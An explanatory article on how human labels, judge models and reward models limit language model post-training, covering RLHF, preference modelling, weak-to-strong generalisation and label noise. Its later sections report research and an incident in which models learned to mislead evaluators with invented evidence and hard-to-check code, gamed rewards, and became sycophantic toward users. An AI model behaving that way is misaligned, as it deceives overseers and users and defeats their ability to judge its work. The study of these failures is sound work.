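# Limits of external supervision in language model post-training: human labels, judge models and reward models

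## Where the training signal comes from and what a ceiling means

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model answers. They show it examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator is usually external: a person, a second language model, or a model trained on people's past choices to give each answer a score. Many researchers have concluded that the evaluator therefore sets a ceiling, a level of quality that more training on its signal cannot pass. Whether it does depends on how the signal reaches the model and on which of several meanings of "ceiling" is intended.

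### The pipeline

The method grew out of work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which looked better. They then fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the agent to maximise it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

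*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, giving a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings were used to train a reward model. In the last step, the policy (the usual name for the model under training, seen as a distribution over possible answers) answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model alone scored the answers. The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

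That last step used no human labels. The reward model judged answers in place of the contractors, none of whom had ranked them, and much of the argument about ceilings concerns the reliability of such a substitute.

### One prompt, two answers

The model card for one release from Skywork, a developer of downloadable reward models, includes a math problem with two answers. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. How many does each person get? Answer A divides 9 apples among 3 people and gets 3. Answer B mistakenly omits Jane, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and reports 4.

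Suppose a human labeller reads two answers, A and B, and records that A is better. This record, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the two answers and the winner. It doesn't include her reason, which was that B left Jane out. The label then becomes training data for a reward model, along with thousands of others.

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares answers in writing. It can explain which of A and B is right and grade each one, and it can do this for every new answer the policy produces. Developers often give it a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. For this question, a rubric might put most of the weight on the final answer being 3 and a little on showing the division by three people. A judge is proprietary if only its owner controls it, such as one that outsiders can use only through a company's paid interface.

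A scalar reward model returns only a number. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores answer A at 0.5625 and answer B at −8.5, while its 8-billion-parameter model scores them at 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models score the correct answer, A, higher, but they use different scales.

In practice, developers mix these sources. Skywork trained the two models on roughly 80,000 preference pairs from public collections and selected some of those pairs using an earlier reward model's scores.

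### From labels to a score

Nearly all scalar reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r$, it reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

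*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes that only the difference between scores matters. Adding 13 to every score for a prompt would change no prediction, so a correct answer can score 0.56 on one Skywork model and 13.69 on the other without any disagreement between them. The size of the gap is also somewhat suspect, because it implies that labellers are more dependable than any group of people is. If both models are read as Bradley–Terry models, the chance of a labeller choosing B is about 1 in 8,600 under the 27-billion-parameter model and about 1 in 8.6 billion under the smaller one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from ever exceeding 95%.

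### From a score to a changed policy

Training now has to make high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that pursued the score alone would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the form given by *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), with slightly different symbols, it is

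$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

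$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B. With $\beta = 1$, the 27-billion-parameter model's gap of about 9 points moves the odds to roughly 8,600 to 1 in favour of A. With $\beta = 5$, the odds move only to about 6 to 1. The starting model matters as much as the reward. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, and a one-in-a-million answer needs a lead of nearly $14\beta$ points to become as likely as one the starting model almost always gives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the same solution so that preference labels can train the policy without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

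The objective leaves open how to compute each update. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out alongside its predecessor PPO. PPO commonly trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with its own group:

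$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage $\hat{A}_i$ and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model, and a KL term again penalises distance from a reference model.

A verifiable reward is an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If six of eight attempts at the apple problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal, even if one solution is far clearer than the rest. If the group contains only A and B and either Skywork model scores them, their advantages are +1 and −1, although the gap between their scores is 9 points with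 one model and 23 with the other.

Yang and colleagues distinguish the source of the reward from the optimiser, which determines how the reward changes the policy. This distinction matters for any claim about ceilings because a poor result may come from either.

### The claim

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, May 2026) makes the broadest version of the claim. It states that current post-training relies on external supervision from "human annotations, proprietary models, or scalar reward models", and adds, "Each imposes a ceiling." It proposes instead a model that writes its own rubrics and learns from its own outputs.

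The reasons Li and colleagues give do not quite match the list. They argue that human judgment cannot supervise capabilities beyond its own, which is a claim about learning. They also say that proprietary interfaces "create dependencies", which is a complaint about who controls the tool. Their remaining reason is that verifiable rewards cover only domains with ground-truth answers, but verifiable rewards are not on the list. They criticize scalar reward models later, in the introduction, as susceptible to reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score well without being good.

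In April 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that rewards from human prejudgement (a person decides whether an action is good before anyone sees its consequences) usually lead to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance" (reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). They argued that the agent cannot discover strategies better than those the human rater appreciates.

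### Three things a ceiling can mean

A signal may be too coarse to distinguish good answers from better ones. Once most of the policy's answers are acceptable, the evaluator scores them alike, the advantages shrink to zero or to noise, and learning stalls. This can happen even when the supervisor knows which answers are better, because the label format discards the difference. A labeller choosing between two answers records the same preference whether the chosen one is slightly better or vastly better. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes this point about the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that one answer wins but not how much better it is.

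To show a limit of this kind, researchers need a gold-standard evaluator, whose judgments they treat as correct and use to check the training signal. The signal's accuracy should fall toward chance on pairs of strong answers that the gold standard can still separate. Training the same policy with the same optimiser on a finer signal should then produce further gains.

Optimisation can also make a policy worse. A reward model may rank ordinary answers well but overrate some unusual ones, and training will push the policy towards those. The measured reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, a pattern known as over-optimisation. A rising reward curve alone therefore doesn't show whether quality is improving. Over-optimisation becomes visible when the training reward and the gold standard are both plotted against training time or KL divergence, and the gold standard turns down while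 the training reward still climbs. This kind of ceiling depends partly on the training procedure. A developer who stops at the gold-standard peak keeps the gain, and new labels can move the peak. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training, on the agent's current behaviour, prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function.

What most people have in mind is a third thing, that the supervisor's own competence bounds the pupil. If labellers cannot see the flaw in a subtle proof, their labels will reward flawed proofs, and more labels from the same people will repeat the mistake. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised a way to measure this with a small model in the place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, used its imperfect predictions to train a much larger one,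 and separately trained the larger one on correct labels to see what it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student on correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor's competence were a hard limit, this number would never rise above 0. A value of 1 means that the weak labels did not reduce the student's performance at all. Values in between mean that the student outperformed its supervisor, but the supervisor's errors still reduced its performance.

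### Cost, licence and access

Some complaints about external supervision concern cost, licensing or control rather than any of these. Christiano and colleagues used a learned reward function because direct human feedback was prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Skywork's licence allows commercial use under stated terms, and the company asks users not to deploy the model in internet services without a security review. The owner of a proprietary judge can change it, reprice it or withdraw it.

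All of these constraints can determine which signal a developer uses, but a larger budget or a different contract removes them without changing the information in each label. They limit learning only indirectly, for instance when a tight budget leaves too few labels to fit a good reward model.

### How a pupil can pass its teacher

Judging a behaviour is often easier than performing it. Christiano and colleagues aimed, among other things, to solve tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, and they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback. The people choosing between clips did not need to know which forces to apply at which joint. In such a case, the evaluator's skill at judging could limit the policy, and that skill may be well above the evaluator's skill at the task.

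A student model does not always inherit its teacher's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It explores complementary knowledge as an explanation, in which the student learned things in pretraining that the teacher did not, and training on the teacher's labels draws them out. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this in a simplified model, where the student learns easy, task-specific features from the teacher and supplies the hard ones from its broader pretraining.

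Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact condition for a simple class of students, those that fit labels by linear projection under squared error. Divide the teacher's error into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student is able to represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it is not. Then

$$\text{teacher's risk} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + A$$

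where risk is mean squared error and $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits the first kind of error in full and filters out the second, so it beats its teacher exactly when $\|e_{\perp}\|^2$ exceeds $A$. In one of their examples the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, and the student's comes out at 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which the same teacher helps the student in one and harms it in the other. No quantity of unlabelled data can tell those two worlds apart, so some correct labels are indispensable. The equations do not cover the nonlinear fine-tuning of a real language model, but they are enough to refute the idea that a teacher's accuracy is a bound by logic alone.

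The best early evidence from real language models comes from Burns and colleagues, and it is mixed. On a set of 22 language-classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two answers people prefer, they recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%. The supervisor's competence therefore did not set a hard limit on the student's in most of these experiments, but students recovered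 little of the gap on reward modelling, the task that post-training depends on.

The students' advantage can also disappear with more training. With unlimited data, simple training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, and on the reward-modelling task large students began to learn their supervisors' errors before finishing a single pass through the data. Burns and colleagues caution that the analogy with human supervision is imperfect. Their students were pretrained on a great deal of human-level work, so the weak labels only had to elicit abilities already displayed in that text. A model whose abilities exceed anything in human writing would have had no such examples to learn from, so eliciting those abilities with human labels might be harder.

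## Random errors in human labels

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often pick different winners, so some of the labels in any preference dataset are probably wrong. If these errors are random, a model trained on the labels can still be more reliable than the people who gave them.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, and one annotator's mistake gives no clue about whether the next will make it too. Ask an odd number $n$ of them and take the majority. The chance that the majority is right is

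$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

which comes to 78% for three annotators, 84% for five and 98% for twenty-five. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it works for any accuracy above 50%. Below 50%, a bigger panel does worse.

Developers usually buy one label on each of many pairs, rather than twenty-five on a single pair, and training the reward model averages them. Among a thousand pairs like the apple problem, where one answer leaves a person out of the count, about 700 of the labels will favour the answer that counts everyone. The standard deviation of that total is only about 14, so it has practically no chance of falling to 500, where the labels would not indicate which answer is better. Fitting one rule to all thousand labels works much like a majority vote, even though each pair received only one label.

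Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap for these pairs is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which predicts a 70% win rate. With perfect labels, the gap would grow without limit. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it shrinks the gaps but doesn't change their signs, and a developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

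Random errors make labeling more expensive because developers need more labels. If annotators are right with probability $p$, the number of labels needed to tell a real preference from chance is roughly proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, so a developer needs about sixteen times as many labels at 55% accuracy as at 70%.

This assumes that errors are independent and that annotators do better than chance on each kind of pair, not just overall. It also assumes that the reward model learns the rule the labels share. A reward model that memorised every label would reproduce the wrong ones too, as the large student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments began to do.

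### How often annotators agree

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers cannot measure an annotator's accuracy $p$ directly, so they report how often annotators agree. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 72% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%, while annotators who were right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of pairs.

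The 72% figure comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project in which paid labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on one subset, and about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably oversights, though discussion also makes people conform.

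On comparisons that several people had labelled, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, and the researchers were as fallible as their 73% agreement with each other implies, the figure would be about 79%. The result is close to that, but the margins of error are several points wide. Even so, the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were "still better to include than to omit".

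Agreement is similar or somewhat higher in recent datasets. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, had three annotators judge each example. Better instructions raised the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons from 0.63 to 0.75, so some of the apparent noise came from unclear instructions. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave a small group of PhD students explicit written criteria and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It still dropped 15% of the samples because the annotators could not settle on a winner.

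Disagreement between labellers also limits how well a reward model can score on a test. A perfect reward model tested against labels that are right 83% of the time would score 83%. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. A score in the sixties may therefore be due more to noise in the test labels than to a failure to learn. On the Reddit data, each doubling of the training comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

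Real differences in taste are harder to handle than accidental mistakes. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. Presumably the conflicting preferences cancelled out and left whatever else was consistent in the data. Where several people have labelled each pair, a developer can keep the split in their votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses "soft labels" for this, so that a vote of four to one becomes 0.8.

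### Judging is often easier than producing

Averaging can make the labels more reliable than any one annotator's, but that alone does not explain how a model could write better than the annotators do. For this to happen, the model's outputs also need to vary.

Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The better of two random drafts is on average $0.56s$ above the mean. If an annotator picks the better one 70% of the time, whatever the gap between them, the chosen draft is still on average $(2 \times 0.7 - 1) \times 0.56s \approx 0.23s$ above the mean. Training moves the model towards the chosen drafts, so the next round of comparisons starts from a higher average. As with the simulated backflip, the annotator only has to recognise the better attempt, for instance by noticing that one of two summaries includes a fact missing from the original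 post.

Imitation lacks this advantage. Stiennon and colleagues point out that a model trained to reproduce human examples has to give some probability to all of them, including the bad ones. The training objective also treats an invented fact the same as a harmless choice of synonym.

They tested the alternative on Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster, keeping 123,169 posts after filtering. They first trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3, to imitate the posters' summaries. Labellers then compared pairs of summaries, some from the models and some from the posters, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. They used the comparisons to train a reward model and then a policy, the same steps that Ouyang and colleagues later applied to GPT-3. To evaluate the policy, labellers compared its summaries with the posters' own.

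Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The larger feedback-trained model's summaries were preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length, which lowered the figure by roughly 5 points. Labellers gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

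A model can clearly outperform the people who wrote its examples. It is unclear whether this one also outperformed its judges, because ordinary Reddit users, not the labellers, wrote the reference summaries. The team also could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human writing for a model to imitate, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

Judging also gets harder as the model improves. Agreement fell to about 65% when people compared two samples from the same trained policy. Developers need many more labels to make up for lower accuracy.

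### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Perhaps neither answer in a pair has to be good if the useful information is in the comparison. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested this on a trivial property, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Their original model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. Training the original model on the reverse preference lowered the average to 1.1.

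They then applied the idea to real post-training, without human labels. They had a small model and an even smaller one each answer every prompt, and always labeled the larger model's answer as the better one. They used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, from the stage before its preference training.

| Model or training data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
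|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, writer of the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, writer of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Student trained on these weak pairs | 63.4 |
| Student trained on Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's own data came from much stronger models, with GPT-4o as the judge at a cost of about $10,000. On the weak pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched the rule that the larger model wins only 80.5% of the time, so about a fifth of the labels were wrong if those choices are taken as correct. Relabelling every pair with GPT-4o's choices produced an average score of 62.9, no better than the crude rule.

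The equal averages make the result look slightly stronger than it is, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen was far better than the student at competition maths (63.1 against 31.2). Other tests give clearer evidence. On one that checks whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen scored lower than the student (64.0 against 71.3), yet the student rose to 78.6 after training on Qwen's answers.

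A student that imitates an answer learns its flaws too, whereas learning from a comparison can cancel the flaws that both answers share. For example, two wrong answers to the apple problem might both miscount the apples as 8, but one correctly divides them among three people while the other leaves out Jane and divides them among two. A student that imitates the first answer learns both the miscount and the correct division. A student that learns to prefer the first answer to the second learns only to count Jane, because the miscount is the same in both.

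Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that a single direction in space describes. Let $\theta^*$ be the perfect direction, and let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between it and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of that difference pointing towards $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The student improves if

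$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

and training stops before it picks up too many of the teachers' errors. Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction at right angles to $\theta^*$, in other words its error, and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. The right-hand side is large only when the teachers' errors line up with the student's. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

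The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for the reasoning models in its open Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further training to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, while training the model to prefer those answers to ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 72.9. Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so the experiment shows that a model can improve by learning to prefer a stronger model's answers even when imitating them makes it worse, but not that it can learn from weaker teachers.

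The difference in quality between the two answers in a pair matters more than the number of pairs, at least up to a point. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality roughly matched training on all 16,500. Geng and colleagues found that gains levelled off once the difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made the student worse, perhaps because training then suppressed answers that were better than the student's own.

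### Errors that point the same way

Real models do not err in random directions. A fixed pair of models differs in habits as well as quality, and every pair of answers repeats the same difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the size of the problem for any irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. If the preferred model uses it in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a fraction $p_r$, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the winner with accuracy

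$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and another in 30%, choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the first model's answer in 80% of pairs. More data doesn't lower this figure, because it depends only on how often each model uses bullet points. When Qwen3 4B supplied the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models.

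Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on data from several such fixed pairs, and its benchmark average fell by 0.14 points. The original data, drawn from many models and ranked by a judge, raised the average by 4.80 points. The two datasets differed in judging as well as in the variety of models that wrote the answers. In a separate test, the team mixed answers from nine models without a judge. This helped three of four students more than single pairs did, but much less than the judged data did. These results are hard to reconcile with the parity that Geng and colleagues reported for students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The students or the particular pairs may explain the difference, but neither set of experiments shows which.

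*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. Preference training raised this rate from 12% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. About half of the training data consisted of pairs that preferred an answer from Qwen3 32B to one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger Qwen switched 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found no examples of the behaviour in the training data, where each pair looked harmless but the larger model's answers were consistently preferred.

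Combining human labels also depends on annotators not sharing the same errors. Suppose the annotators from the earlier example, who are right 70% of the time, all fall for the same flaw on one pair in five. On the remaining pairs each is independently right 87.5% of the time, so individual accuracy is still 70%. A majority of twenty-five is now right on 80% of pairs instead of 98%, and a larger panel would do no better. Any two of these annotators agree about 83% of the time, compared with 58% when errors are independent, so the panel with shared errors looks more reliable even though a majority vote cannot remove those errors.

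## Errors that human evaluators share

When annotators make the same mistake, collecting more labels makes a reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose one answer in each pair is correct, the other is a polished argument for a false conclusion, and only 30% of annotators pick the correct one. A majority of three annotators is then right 22% of the time, a majority of five 16%, and a majority of twenty-five 2%. For annotators who are independently right 70% of the time, majorities of the same sizes are right 78%, 84% and 98% of the time.

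Training on single labels has the same result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting score gap for these pairs is $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, so the false answer gets the higher score. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.22 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000. Lowering $\beta$ compensates for random noise, but here it strengthens the preference for the false answer. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the trained model favours the false one by 7 to 3 at $\beta = 1$ and by 69 to 1 at $\beta = 0.2$.

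An overall accuracy figure can hide errors that annotators share. Annotators who are right on 30% of the pairs in one tenth of the data, and on about 74% of the rest, are still right on 70% overall. Training then rewards the policy for writing more answers of the kind they wrongly prefer.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces such answers when nobody intends it to. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the reading task, a model receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

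For the reading task, the team trained one reward model on people's earlier verdicts on such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators tested programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

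The team then trained 7-billion-parameter models on these rewards and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
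|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison holds correctness constant. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

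Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Evaluators did not try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, for instance by arguing for one answer and then choosing the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

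Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness. Correctness then improved, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem, because the same kind of optimisation worked with a better reward. The finding also differs from over-optimisation of a learned reward. In that case, a person might see at once that the high-scoring answers were bad, whereas people in this study also judged wrong answers to be correct.

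The evaluators in the experiment worked under time limits, and people with more time might catch the errors they missed. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, and untimed people also designed the programming tests. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of different abilities or give anyone more time. They also tried to detect the errors with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

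### A shared taste for agreement

People can also share a preference that is against their own interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Changing the weights of the two signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the thumbs signal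 scores it two points above. The candid answer leads by 0.7 points if the primary signal has 90% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if that share falls to 60%.

As one of its checks before the launch, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like it. But a test tends to repeat the errors in the training signal when it collects the same kind of judgement from the same kind of people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched based on the user data. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

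The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company did not report the effect of removing the thumbs signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in behavior that signal caused. The case also doesn't show that human feedback must lead to flattery, because OpenAI had trained the previous version, which it restored, with rewards that kept flattery under control.

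### Good strategies that raters mark down

Evaluators can also reject good outputs. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this puts a ceiling on the performance of a policy trained on human judgments. An expert who judges a fitness plan in advance has not seen how it affects anyone's heart rate. If the plan is better than it looks, the expert rates it too low, and training makes the policy less likely to propose it again. If most experts undervalue the plan for the same reason, asking more of them does not help.

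Silver and Sutton accept human feedback as a "grounded reward" when it arises from the effects of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good provides such a reward, but an expert who rates the recipe does not. They add that a system trained to match the expert answers of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that moving beyond such views took experiments.

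Their best examples come from domains with exact checks. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Both programs were judged by whether the proof was valid or the game was won, regardless of what an expert would have thought of the individual steps.

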